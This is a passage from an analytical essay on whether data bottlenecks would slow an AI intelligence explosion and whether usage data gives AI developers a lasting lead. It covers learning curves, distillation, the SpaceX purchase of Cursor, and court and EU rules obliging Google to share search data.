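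This weakness would matter more once AI began inventing techniques. Today's models learned how the Transformer, the network design they are built on, works from millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs, rather than from the original paper. A new technique would have no such literature. AI could write up its discovery, but the next model wouldn't learn much from a few papers, so AI would have to produce many varied examples. Davidson calls this extra work a "paradigm tax".

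The other difficulty arises when training data has to be better than anything people can produce. Developers now improve their data by filtering out poor examples, paying experts for demonstrations and building environments around existing software. All these methods draw on human skill. To go beyond the best human work, AI would have to use computing power to think at length and produce demonstrations better than any it had seen. Davidson thinks this is possible because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. In some fields the data is already close to the human limit, and if progress there hasn't slowed, the difficulty may be small.

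Davidson argues that neither obstacle would stop progress from accelerating, because each makes every step harder by about the same amount. In an example in the notes to the Forethought essay, AI would take four months to go from human level to somewhat superhuman, then one more to reach superintelligence. With a data bottleneck, the steps might take six months and one and a half. The two steps together would take 50% longer, but the second would still take a quarter as long as the first.

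The argument depends on the handicap staying the same. Suppose the first step takes $T$ months without a handicap, each later step takes a fraction $q$ of the time of the one before, and the handicap multiplies the time of the first step by $h$ and grows by a factor $g$ at each step after that. Step $n$ then takes

$$T_n = hT\,(qg)^{\,n-1}$$

months, and progress accelerates only if $qg$ is below 1. In Davidson's example, $q$ is a quarter, so the handicap would have to quadruple at every step to stop the acceleration. If each step would otherwise have been only 10% shorter than the last, a handicap that grew by about 11% a step would be enough.

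Davidson has a good reason to expect $g$ to be close to 1, since no new technique would have an existing literature. $g$ could fall below 1 if AI became better at learning from few examples, or rise if work became harder to check as AI moved further beyond human understanding. Davidson's estimate that data bottlenecks would at most double the length of the explosion is a judgment about these considerations rather than a calculation.

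One reader replied that an explosion might not start until AI had roughly human sample efficiency, because researchers must keep updating their sense of which ideas are promising. Davidson's notes contain a partial answer, which is that people would at first keep doing the parts of research with little data, and AI working alone could compensate for its lower sample efficiency with constant testing and very long periods of thought.

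Evidence that software alone could sustain an explosion is also thin. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill examine the returns to research, $r$, where doubling the research input multiplies software efficiency by $2^r$. An explosion needs $r$ above 1. Some of their estimates are above 1 and some below, but all fall below 1 after adjusting for the limited supply of computing power for experiments. In that calculation, computing power accounts for about two thirds of research output, so adding only AI researchers gives about a third of the original return.

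Ho and Whitfill add that an explosion would be less likely if most past software progress came from better data, and they propose controlled experiments to test this. Davidson accepts that a large share may have come from data. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled shows that AI can already speed up research, but not that the acceleration would continue if the supply of chips stopped growing.

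### Whether learning methods transfer

Reed doubts that researchers could develop a very good learning method in a data centre, because they would lack varied, real problems to test it on. He quotes Bradley's warning against treating AI companies as "a black box separate from the world".

Davidson replies that a learning method can transfer to a new field even when the network it produces can't. A network trained to play chess can't play Go, but the same training method, AlphaZero, produced networks that mastered each game. Researchers developed the Transformer for text, and it also worked for images, sound and robot control. Humans evolved their ability to learn while hunting on the savanna, and now use it to study string theory.

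The AI examples show that one method can work in many fields, but not that it can do so with little data. AlphaZero had to practise each game separately, in a simulator that followed the rules perfectly. Robots are a harder test. Patel points out in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026) that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm remotely within hours, while millions of hours of demonstrations haven't taught AI to use robots for complex, open-ended tasks. Of Davidson's examples, only human learning needs little data in fields that played no part in its development.

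Davidson proposes a way to look for an AI method that, like human learning, works on tasks it was not developed for. Researchers would develop methods on some digital tasks, such as coding and mathematics, then test them on very different ones, such as World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and convoluted government IT systems. They would keep the methods that transferred well and also try them on a few real jobs, whereas human evolution involved no comparable selection for office work.

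This is a good answer to Reed's claim that a data centre has no suitable problems. A method that learned unfamiliar software from a handful of examples would have passed a real test of learning, even if the software had no customers. The remaining weakness is that digital tests usually give clear scores, while a lawyer may get only a vague complaint from a client, months after the mistake. A method could do well on every digital test and still learn poorly from vague, delayed feedback.

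### How much experience a new job would take

In the same June essay, Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while leading models train on tens or hundreds of trillions. Larger models need less data, but they can't close a gap of that size. The Chinchilla scaling law, a widely used formula from Google DeepMind, predicts a model's error from its number of parameters $N$ and training tokens $D$:

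$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

An infinitely large model would eliminate the middle term. If the original model divided its computation optimally between size and data, the larger one could reach the same error with less data by a factor of

$$\left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With the published values of about 0.34 for $\alpha$ and 0.28 for $\beta$, the saving is a factor of 8.5, which Patel rounds to ten. Under this formula, even models of unlimited size would need thousands of times as much text as a person.

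The essay *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* disputes the comparison because a teenager who learns to drive in 30 hours has already spent almost two decades learning how objects and people behave. It cites an experiment in which Dubey and colleagues disguised the objects in a simple video game. People finished the original game in under two minutes but needed more than 20 minutes for the disguised version. In the comments, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied that no existing general-purpose method would let an AI learn to drive in 30 hours, even after 18 years' worth of time in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading.

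The essay also concludes that most ways of closing the gap would require more computation than leading systems use now. That would be a problem for Davidson's forecast, because a software intelligence explosion has to run on roughly the chips it starts with. In a 2025 reply to Patel, Greenblatt estimated that a human lifetime of learning takes about $3\times10^{23}$ operations and expected AI training runs to reach $10^{27}$ soon. If AI used both data and computation as efficiently as a person does, one such run would provide enough computation for about 3,300 lifetimes of learning. If learning from as little data as a person needs took thousands of times more computation than a brain uses, most of that advantage would disappear.

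Davidson lists several ways AI could reach human sample efficiency: better training from scratch, better learning within the context window, synthetic data made from a small real sample, and entirely new approaches. Davidson is unsure that better training from scratch will achieve this but expects some combination to work. Davidson calculates that, with such a method, 1,000 people in each job could give AI about 300 years of experience in that job by recording their screens and wearing head cameras for four months.

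The arithmetic is right, since 4,000 months is 333 years. Whether that is enough depends on the learner. Suppose a person becomes good at a job after three years.

| Data AI needs compared with a person | Experience needed | People recording for four months |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 3 years | 9 |
| 100 times as much | 300 years | 900 |
| 10,000 times as much | 30,000 years | 90,000 |
| 1,000,000 times as much | 3 million years | 9 million |

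So the plan could work even if AI needed about 100 times as much data as a person, which makes it less demanding than Davidson suggests. It would fail if AI learned new jobs as inefficiently as today's models learn language. The ratio for a new job could be well below the ratio for language, because a trained model already contains a lot of relevant information. But current practice isn't encouraging, since Patel reports that developers use at least hundreds of experts for each skill they want to teach.

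Three hundred years of recordings would also leave out the delayed results that people see over a long career. Nobody in the sample would be recorded for more than four months, so the recordings wouldn't connect a loan officer's decision with a default two years later, though old files could supply some of those connections. The recordings would also show people's choices and mistakes rather than the model's own, and a model that acts differently from the people it learned from would still need practice.

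Reed accepts that AI companies might pay people to record their work, but thinks progress would still be tied to the pace and cost of the real economy. If every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated the job, he told Transformer, developers would need months of recordings to begin, their first attempt at training would fail, and learning to use the new kind of data would take longer still. He expects such delays to add several years. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for leading developers, told the newsletter that it can hire "only so many" top experts in attacking AI systems and that rushing the work produces "slop". Davidson thinks a sample-efficient learner would solve much of this, since it could learn from messy recordings as people do. Firms might also refuse to share their data, which Davidson considers a bigger uncertainty than the time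 needed to record it.

### What each side expects to happen first

| Forecast | First | Then | Finally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2025 | Models learn on the job | Copies spread through the economy and pool their lessons | Superintelligence, possibly without better algorithms |
| Reed, May 2026 | AI automates AI research | Companies deploy AI and gather data, field by field | Superintelligence across most fields |
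| Forethought, September 2026 | AI automates AI research | Progress accelerates in a data centre and yields an efficient learning method | AI learns thousands of occupations |

Reed and Davidson agree that AI companies lack data on most jobs and that AI could automate its own research before it masters those jobs. They disagree about how sample-efficient the next learning methods will be. If a method can learn a job from only a few people's experience, Davidson's sequence is plausible even if most of Reed's premises are true. If it needs the experience of thousands or millions of people for each job, companies would probably have to deploy AI widely to collect that experience, as Reed expects.

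Patel now agrees with Davidson about the order of events. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. Patel now thinks the resulting progress will produce AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel's reasons include AI's recent progress in fields where answers are easy to verify, and METR's findings at Anthropic.

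Kokotajlo made a similar argument in reply to Patel's 2025 essay, predicting that learning methods that seemed likely to arrive in 2032 would instead arrive later in the same year that AI surpassed human programmers. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still believes that today's models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. However, Patel now expects automated researchers to supply those abilities, rather than years of ordinary research, as he expected in the 2025 essay.

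In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast from November, Davidson, too, still argues that neither a shortage of data nor AI that excels only in the lab would stop the explosion. Other researchers still disagree widely about the dates. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

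The number of users matters much less in Davidson's sequence than in Reed's. A company that could learn a job from 900 people would need access to only a few workplaces in each field, and it could pay for that without having the most popular model. If it needed experience from millions of people, paying them all to record their work would be extremely expensive, so a company whose customers already used its model for that work would have an advantage.

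## Whether an early lead in users turns into a lasting lead in capability

Having the most users will probably give a developer a lead of months in general capability, but not a permanent one. The developer could keep individual customers for much longer, because a model that has learned one company's work would be expensive to replace. Rivals have so far caught up with most leading models within a year, but models learned little from use during that period, so future leads could last longer.

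### Three sources of first-mover advantage

A first-mover advantage is a benefit a company gets from starting early that a later rival can't get just by doing equally good work. Early users could give an AI developer such an advantage in three ways. What the developer learns from all its customers together improves the product for everyone, and what it learns about each customer makes it harder for that customer to leave. Users also bring in revenue, which pays for chips and researchers.

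Revenue would favour the leader even if no model learned from use. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that computing power matters most in deciding which companies can compete at the frontier. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Vipra and Korinek (2024) also expect economies of scale and scope to concentrate the market for the most capable models, with intense competition among the rest. So if the company with the most users stays ahead, a forecaster can't conclude that its model is learning from them, because the lead may come only from the revenue they bring in.

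### What ten times the use is worth

Suppose two developers start together with equally good methods, and each pools what it learns from all its own users, but one gets ten times as much use. If reducible error falls as a power of experience, with exponent $\alpha$, the follower's reducible error is always $10^{\alpha}$ times the leader's. If use were the only source of progress and each developer's rate of use stayed constant, the follower would need ten years to learn what the leader learned in one.

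But both developers also improve through better algorithms and more computation. In the table, this progress halves the reducible error every six months, a rate chosen for illustration.

| Learning curve | Follower's reducible error | Follower's lag, at most |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 0.1$ | 1.26 times the leader's | 2 months |
| $\alpha = 0.3$ | 2 times | 6 months |
| $\alpha = 0.5$ | 3.2 times | 10 months |
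| A ceiling that both have reached | The same | None |

In the first three rows, the lag persists but doesn't grow. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a follower with a tenth of the users would still have the better model if its algorithms were three months ahead.

The leader might not keep ten times the use. Let $R$ be its accumulated experience divided by the follower's, and let capability be experience to the power $\gamma$, as in the minimal model of the loop. If customers divide their work between the two models in proportion to capability raised to the power $b$, new experience arrives in the ratio

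$$\frac{dD_1/dt}{dD_2/dt} = R^{\,b\gamma}.$$

The leader's relative advantage in experience grows only if the ratio of its new work to the follower's is larger than $R$, which requires $b\gamma$ to be above 1. With $\gamma = 0.1$ and $R = 10$, the leader's model is 1.26 times as capable as the follower's, and it would have to attract more than ten times as much new work for the advantage to grow. If $b = 5$, it attracts only about 3.2 times as much, so the advantage shrinks.

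Since $b$ measures switching between developers, it can be much higher than the elasticity of total use. Programmers who always pick the best model could push it above 10. But those programmers would leave just as quickly if a rival's new base model overtook the leader's, so a high $b$ makes a lead easier to lose as well as faster to build.

### How a follower can win with less data

Economists have worked out what happens when companies also compete on price. Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, study an incumbent and an entrant that both learn from their customers. In each period, one of them serves the whole market. Customers value firm $i$'s product at $s_i + f_i(N_i)$, where $s_i$ is its value without any learning, $N_i$ is the number of periods the firm has served the market, and $f_i$ is its learning curve. With pooled learning,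 the entrant $E$ beats the incumbent $I$ if

$$s_E - s_I \;\ge\; (1-\delta)\sum_{j=0}^{\infty}\delta^{j}\,\big[f_I(N_I+j) - f_E(N_E+j)\big].$$

The discount factor $\delta$, between 0 and 1, measures how much the firms care about the next period compared with this one. The right-hand side is the incumbent's advantage. It averages how much more the incumbent's product would have gained from learning, now and in every later period, if each firm had all the customers from now on.

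Suppose the incumbent has served the market for ten periods and the entrant for one. Each period adds one point of value, up to a ceiling of ten, and $\delta$ is 0.9. The incumbent has gained nine more points from learning, but its advantage is only about 3.5 points because it has nothing left to learn, while the entrant can still improve. An entrant whose product was four points better in other ways would win, even though customers would at first get five points less value from it. It could afford to charge less until it caught up. Without the ceiling, the incumbent's advantage would be the full nine points.

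The entrant can also win by learning more from the same data. That matters for AI because learning methods are still changing. A developer that found a much more sample-efficient method could overtake a rival that had far more usage data, unless the rival soon found or copied the method.

### When one company takes the whole market

Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021), in *Competing with Big Data*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion about followers. In their model, two firms take turns investing in quality, and customers move towards the better product. A firm with market share $D$ that wants to improve its quality by $x$ pays

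$$c(x, D) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,g\,x^2 + h\,x\,(1-D),$$

where $g$ sets how hard it is to innovate and $h$ how much user data helps. A larger share today makes improvement cheaper tomorrow, which leads to a still larger share. Eventually the market tips, meaning that one firm captures all the demand, at least in the periods when it invests.

This happens from almost any starting point. If we measure the difference in quality so that the firms share the market whenever it lies between −1 and 1, the starting differences from which neither firm ever takes all the demand over $T$ periods form an interval shorter than

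$$\frac{2}{\left(1+\frac{h}{2g}\right)^{T/2}}.$$

With $g = h = 0.5$ and 20 periods, that is about 0.035, or less than 2% of the range. After the market tips, both firms almost stop innovating. The loser gives up because it knows the winner could match any improvement at lower cost, which leaves the winner with little reason to innovate.

The result depends on quality having no upper limit. Prüfer and Schottmüller acknowledge that if there were a limit, the follower would catch up as the leader approached it. Their cost formula also leaves out diminishing returns to data, since each extra point of market share saves the same amount for a given improvement, however much data the firm already has. This is a poor description of common tasks, such as the popular queries at Cliqz. It may be a better description of work with an endless supply of new problems, but the follower could still improve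 at such work through research or paid demonstrations.

Two simulation studies suggest that diminishing returns may not protect a follower. *The Perils of Exploration under Competition* (2019) finds that even a small data advantage leads to a large difference in market share when firms compete for users while they learn. Earlier studies missed this because they looked at one firm learning alone. *Competing Bandits* (2020) adds that a better learning algorithm collects better data as well as more of it. In a version where enough users choose a firm at random, however, the better algorithm prevails because those users give the follower data to learn from.

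### Why leaving could become expensive

In the August 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argues that AI companies currently have little to keep customers from leaving. A programmer can start a project with OpenAI's Codex and finish it with Anthropic's Claude Code. Once a model improves from session to session, switching would be like firing an employee who has months of knowledge about the organisation and training a replacement. Patel expects AI companies to earn large margins from locked-in customers.

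Hagiu (2024), in *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, makes a similar argument about versions of ChatGPT customised for one company. Such a version improves as the company's employees use it, but their use doesn't improve the general model. This can keep a customer for years without adding to the developer's lead in general capability. A rival could build a much better model and still struggle to win over an insurer whose current model has adapted to its forms, exceptions and staff.

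Hagiu and Wright's theory casts some doubt on the large margins. They find that, given the same learning curves, the winning firm earns less from per-customer learning than from pooled learning, because customers who expect to be locked in will demand a lower price before they commit. If customers think only about the present, the winner can charge as much as it would with pooled learning. Patel agrees that large companies will see the danger of lock-in, but thinks many will accept it because the alternative is a model that doesn't learn.

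The two kinds of learning can also strengthen each other. A company that expects to keep one AI model for years wants the one that other companies will also choose, since their use will improve it. If everyone expects the incumbent to win, it can win even with a worse product. But Hagiu and Wright judge in *Data-enabled learning* that network effects based on data are usually weaker than ordinary ones, such as those that keep people on a social network.

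The strength of the lock-in depends partly on whether the lessons are stored in written notes or in the model's weights. A customer could give written notes to a rival's model, which might use them nearly as well, but one model's weight updates are of little use to another with a different design. Patel expects that mainly large companies will be able to afford personalised weights, which assumes that small adapters can't hold what a company needs its model to know. If they can, many customers could share one base model, and small businesses could afford personalisation too.

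Customers now have more suppliers, but still rely mainly on one. Demirer and colleagues found that the share of companies using several models on Microsoft's Azure rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025. The second model may be an experiment, but it also gives a company an alternative if its main supplier raises prices.

### Pressure to release the best model early

If a model learns a lot from being used, a developer that keeps it in-house misses out on that learning. Patel argues that during a wait like the four months before Anthropic released Mythos, a competitor with a worse model could be learning from customers and catching up.

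The disadvantage of releasing later would be largest at first and then shrink. Suppose two equally good developers each learn only from public use of their new model, and use is steady after release. If one releases in February and the other in June, then by July the first has five months of use to learn from and the second has one. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the later developer has 17% more reducible error in July, but only 4% more by the following February. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the difference falls from 124% to 22% over the same period. Logs from earlier models and from the developer's own staff would reduce these differences further.

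So the pressure would be strongest when developers are nearly level and each expects customers to settle on a supplier soon. Taking precautions could then lead to larger losses. Under Patel's assumptions, a developer would lose customers as well as revenue from a delay for security reasons, like the one for Mythos.

A developer also has reasons to delay releasing a model. It can use the unreleased model to speed up its own research, and its rivals can't train on answers from a model they can't use. Epoch AI lists the second reason as a limit on imitation, since frontier companies could keep their best models for themselves or for selected customers. A developer that cares only about staying ahead might delay release if the model speeds up research more than users would help improve the model.

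### Learning from a rival's answers

A follower can train its own model on a leading model's answers, which developers often call distillation. The follower can then gain some of what the leader learned from millions of users without having those users. Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude.

A model can learn much of another model's reasoning ability from a small amount of data. According to Epoch AI, about four billion tokens are enough in the case of DeepSeek-R1, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. Results vary a lot with the size of the model being trained. After learning from R1, a model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1 itself, while one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

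Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation multiplies a follower's effective computation several times over, though probably by less than ten. It cautions that distilled models may do better on benchmarks than in general use, and that reasoning in varied settings still requires large-scale reinforcement learning. A follower might therefore quickly copy general lessons, such as a better way to structure code, but miss rare ones because it doesn't know which questions to ask. Lessons specific to one customer would be the hardest to copy, since outsiders can't access that customer's version of the model.

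### New base models and old data

In a talk reported by Knowledge at Wharton, Kartik Hosanagar of the Wharton School used BloombergGPT to show how quickly a data advantage can disappear. Bloomberg trained the model on its large collection of financial data, and it did better than GPT-3 on financial tasks, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overtook it within a year. General improvements in models helped more on financial tasks than Bloomberg's specialised data did.

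Hosanagar concluded that a collection of data gives no lasting advantage, but that a product that keeps learning from its users could give one. Radsch (2026), in *Layered Data Layered Power*, similarly argues that market power comes from control over future data rather than from the size of existing datasets, with Google Search as the main example. BloombergGPT doesn't contradict this, because it was trained once and not repeatedly updated with data from its users. A developer with a live product can train each new base model on both old and new usage logs.

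But Hosanagar also said that the most powerful loop is one in which the system checks its own attempts, with no people involved. A company with few customers can run such a loop if it has enough computing power, so a lead in users may matter least in the fields where AI improves fastest.

### Composer and its borrowed base model

Cursor's coding model, Composer, is evidence for both sides of this argument. Cursor had many programmers as customers, but it built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, a Moonshot model whose weights anyone can download. It chose Kimi after comparing candidates on their knowledge of code, ability to predict Cursor's own codebase and ability to keep track of a program's state.

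Composer 2.5, which uses the same base, came close to the best models available on an independent index of coding agents. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that it scored 63, compared with 67 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 65 for GPT-5.5, each in its own developer's coding tool. A task cost $0.44 with Composer's fast version and $4.14 with Claude at its highest setting.

Learning from deployment can help a company that has users but no base model of its own. Cursor knew which tasks programmers brought to it, and could train its model Composer in the same software that its customers used. It didn't need to match the leaders' spending on pretraining to compete with them on code.

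The same facts weaken the case for a lasting advantage. Moonshot made a base model good enough for Composer without access to Cursor's customers, and any of Cursor's competitors could download it. They would lack Cursor's logs, but Cursor credits most of Composer's gains to further pretraining and simulated tasks, which a competitor could also pay for. Nobody has published a version of Composer trained without what Cursor learned from its users, so how much those users contributed to its capability is unknown.

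A company that is behind in users but ahead in computing power can also buy another company's lead in users instead of winning customers one at a time. In April 2026, SpaceX obtained the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion, or to pay $10 billion for the two companies' joint work, and Cursor began training new models from scratch on SpaceX's hardware. The price covered a product, a staff and revenue as well as data.

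### How long leads have lasted

Demirer and colleagues found that the most-used model on OpenRouter typically kept its position for only a few months in 2025. No model led in every kind of work, so a developer could be ahead in programming but behind in marketing.

Open-weight models provide a longer record of how quickly followers catch up. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put their average lag behind the best closed models at about three months in October 2025. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI estimated a lag of four months, with a gap in overall capability similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag is longer for some skills. Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test about furniture assembly in September, and six to seven months in cybersecurity in October. The UK's AI Security Institute had estimated four to seven months for cybersecurity, according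 to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

These figures depend on how one measures the lag. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in June that the open model GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months, with a score of 51 on a common index. But Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60, so a follower can match an older model quickly and still be far behind the current one.

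In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 came much closer. It beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results, and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Moonshot chose the benchmarks, but the newsletter Interconnects reported that the model also ranked third on the independent Artificial Analysis index. Interconnects argued that distillation explained at most a small part of the result, and that Moonshot's work on data, algorithms and training environments explained more of it.

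Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) contrasts Kimi K3 with Dario Amodei's estimate, made ten weeks earlier, that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Kimi K3's results were on general benchmarks, so they are compatible with his estimate. Epoch AI's October figure for cybersecurity is at the lower end of Amodei's range.

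This record is evidence against a strong data flywheel up to now. People can run an open-weight model on their own computers without sending its developer any data, so the developer sees only part of its use. If data from users had been decisive, open models should have fallen steadily further behind. But the record can't show what will happen once leading developers train heavily on real work, as SpaceXAI did with Cursor's data for Grok 4.5. An early sign of a flywheel would be open models falling further behind in the kinds of work where the leaders train on their users' sessions, while the lag elsewhere stayed the same.

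## Who holds usage data and who may train on it

A developer can usually train on much less of its models' use than you would expect from its number of users. Consumers can opt out, business contracts usually forbid training, and many people use a model through another company's product. These limits most restrict data from professional work, from which a model could learn the most about other people's jobs. Developers can try to buy access to that work. Regulators have begun to make Google share data from its search engine, but not data from AI agents.

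### Consumer and business terms

In August 2025, Anthropic announced that people with Free, Pro and Max accounts would choose whether it could train on new or resumed chats and sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, in those accounts. It had not previously trained on consumers' chats by default, but the new setting allowed training unless the user turned it off. Anthropic keeps the data for up to five years if the user allows training and for 30 days otherwise. The change did not apply to its business, government and education products or its API.

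OpenAI's and Google's 2025 terms also treated consumer and business data differently. OpenAI could train on chats from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user opted out, but it needed a customer's permission to train on data from business accounts or the API. Google could train on consumer chats with Gemini, depending on the user's activity settings, but it needed permission to train on content from companies that paid for Gemini in its office software. Developers who used the free version of Google's API were already giving it data instead of money, since Google could use their prompts to improve its products but did not use paying customers' prompts this way.

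OpenAI's API traffic has grown much faster than ChatGPT's user count, so under these terms OpenAI can't train on its fastest-growing kind of use without permission.

Contracts that forbid training can do more harm through the kind of data they remove than through the amount. Suppose half of a model's use falls under such contracts and a fifth of the rest comes from people who opt out, leaving the developer 40% of the total to train on. If that 40% were a random sample, then with an error exponent of 0.1, the model's reducible error would be only about 10% higher than if the developer could use everything. But the contracts may remove nearly all the insurance claims and loan decisions while leaving homework and recipes, which won't teach a model to settle claims. A business customer can still describe a failure to the developer, which could build a practice environment around it, but the developer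 then learns only what the customer chooses to report.

Privacy law adds another limit, because users often can't give permission on behalf of the people they write about. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* gives the example of a web search for the footballer Kylian Mbappé. Google can remove every trace of the person who searched, but Mbappé's name is still in the query, so any company that receives such data must follow the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. A doctor's chats about patients would raise a more serious version of the same problem.

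### If companies refuse to share

In the September 2026 essay for Forethought, Davidson calls companies' refusal to let AI developers train on their data "the strong default today". Many companies depend on data that their competitors lack, and a model trained on that data could help those competitors. Davidson reports that AI companies now win business customers by promising never to train on the customers' data.

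If companies kept refusing to let developers train on their data, pooled learning would have to rely on consumers, paid demonstrations and the developer's own staff. The developer with the most business customers would then earn revenue from them but learn little, so data would do little to concentrate the AI industry. Companies with valuable records would also keep their advantage over newcomers in their own industries.

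Davidson expects many companies to make a deal eventually. They could, for example, sell themselves to an AI developer. Suppose an insurer expects future profits worth $10 billion, and its records would let the developer earn $30 billion by automating claims across the industry. Any price between those amounts would leave both better off, and the developer could pay in its own shares. Davidson accepts that a chief executive might refuse because they wanted to keep running the business, or hold out for more money.

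A company that holds out takes a risk if its competitors have similar records, because the developer may need only one of them to sell. The number of companies the developer needs depends on sample efficiency. If recordings of 900 claims handlers were enough, one large insurer might employ that many, but if it took 90,000, the developer would need deals with much of the industry.

Sales would favour the developers with the most money, whether or not they had the most users. If a company could sell the same records to several developers, all of their models could learn the job. If the buyer insisted on exclusive access, it might end up with the best model for that work, and sellers it had paid in shares would profit from its dominance.

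Davidson finds another kind of deal more convincing. The developer trains a version of the model on one company's data and agrees that this version will work only for that company. The company keeps its advantage, but Davidson concedes that AI would learn more slowly than if many firms pooled their data. Such a deal could still fail if the company didn't trust the developer, if employees resisted being replaced, or if the law delayed the use of customers' data. (Davidson doubts that the law would be much of an obstacle.)

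Besides locking customers in, exclusive versions could make the customers' own industries more concentrated. If a large insurer has ten times as many claims to learn from as a small one, and the error exponent is 0.3, the small insurer's version will have twice the reducible error of the large insurer's. With pooled learning, both would use the same model.

Davidson argues that companies in competitive industries can't keep refusing to let developers train on their data, because once one company has automated its work, the others will struggle to hold out. But this pressure could lead them to sign exclusive deals of their own instead of pooling their data. In the August essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel suggests that developers might also pressure companies that refuse by denying them their best models. That threat is weak as long as a rival has a model nearly as good and promises not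 to train on the customer's data.

### SpaceX's purchase of Cursor

People often use a model through another company's product. Cursor sold programmers subscriptions to an editor that offered models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and paid those companies for the computation. According to Semafor, Cursor was one of Anthropic's biggest customers. Cursor's software could record whether a programmer kept the code Claude wrote. A count of Claude's users would include these programmers, even though Cursor held the best evidence of how well Claude had done.

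SpaceX absorbed Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, in February 2026, and in June it used its option to buy Cursor for $60 billion in shares. According to The Stack, SpaceX said it had spent recent months "jointly training a model with Cursor" and would soon offer the model in Cursor and in its own coding tool, Grok Build. Musk's Grok models had been weak at coding, and Semafor expected Cursor's large store of data to help SpaceX compete with Anthropic and OpenAI. Cursor later emphasised the data when it announced Grok 4.5.

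The joint training shows that two companies can combine data and computing power without a merger. Buying Cursor gave SpaceX lasting control, including a say over whether any other developer could use the data. The purchase may have strengthened competition in coding models by helping a developer that was behind, but it also reduced the chance that Cursor would license its data to several developers.

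SpaceX's access to Cursor's usage data still has limits. Buying Cursor doesn't give SpaceX permissions that users had withheld from Cursor. Anthropic and OpenAI could also stop supplying models to Cursor, which now belongs to a competitor. If programmers left Cursor because they preferred those models, SpaceX would keep the old sessions but get fewer new ones.

### The American order to share search data

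A US court has found that usage data helped Google protect its monopoly in search. In August 2024, it ruled that Google had unlawfully maintained that monopoly through agreements that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers. The US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) summarises the court's reasoning about remedies. The agreements gave Google data that its rivals lacked. Google used the data to improve its search engine, which attracted more users and advertising revenue, and it spent some of that revenue on the next agreements.

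The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) requires Google to share two kinds of data with approved competitors. The first is information about its web index, such as each page's address, when Google first saw it and last visited it, and how likely it is to be spam. The second is the user data Google uses to build two internal systems, GLUE and RankEmbed. Google must supply the user data at least twice, at marginal cost. It doesn't have to share its algorithms, ranking signals or finished language models. The court declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser or stop paying to be the default search engine.

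AI companies can qualify to receive the data if they plan to invest and compete in or with the search or search advertising markets. The court included them because it saw generative AI as a potential threat to Google's dominance. Every recipient must also meet security standards, accept audits and pose no risk to national security. Recipients may use the data only to serve people through a search engine, search advertising or a generative AI product, and they need permission to share it.

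Progress has been slow. In May, the US Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs’ First Status Report on Google’s Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026) put the likely start of access at late fall 2026 or early winter 2027 "at the earliest". The plaintiffs first have to decide on privacy safeguards, and Google then has up to six months to implement them. A few days later, the judge refused to suspend data sharing during Google's appeal, though Google can ask again. According to MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026), the judge refused because sharing was still months away, so nobody could yet assess the harm it might do.

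Google is appealing the whole ruling, PPC Land reported in May. In its October brief, the Justice Department defends data sharing and asks the appeals court to revisit the decision to allow payments. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides asked for a hearing as early as December 9. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that Google has complained to the trial court that the enforcers' proposed measures go further than the court's order.

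### Europe's rules for search engines and chatbots

Google also has to share search data under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that regulates the largest online platforms. Its first offer excluded AI chatbots and left out 90% to 100% of unique queries, and the European Commission found no meaningful uptake. In the Cliqz experiment, rare queries were the ones that still benefited from more data, so Google's filter removed most of what a competitor needed. PPC Land, which read the Commission's full decision, describes the filtered data as close to useless.

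The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) announced new binding terms on July 16. Google must admit chatbots that can search the web and start sharing data in January 2027. These terms differ from the American ones in several ways.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
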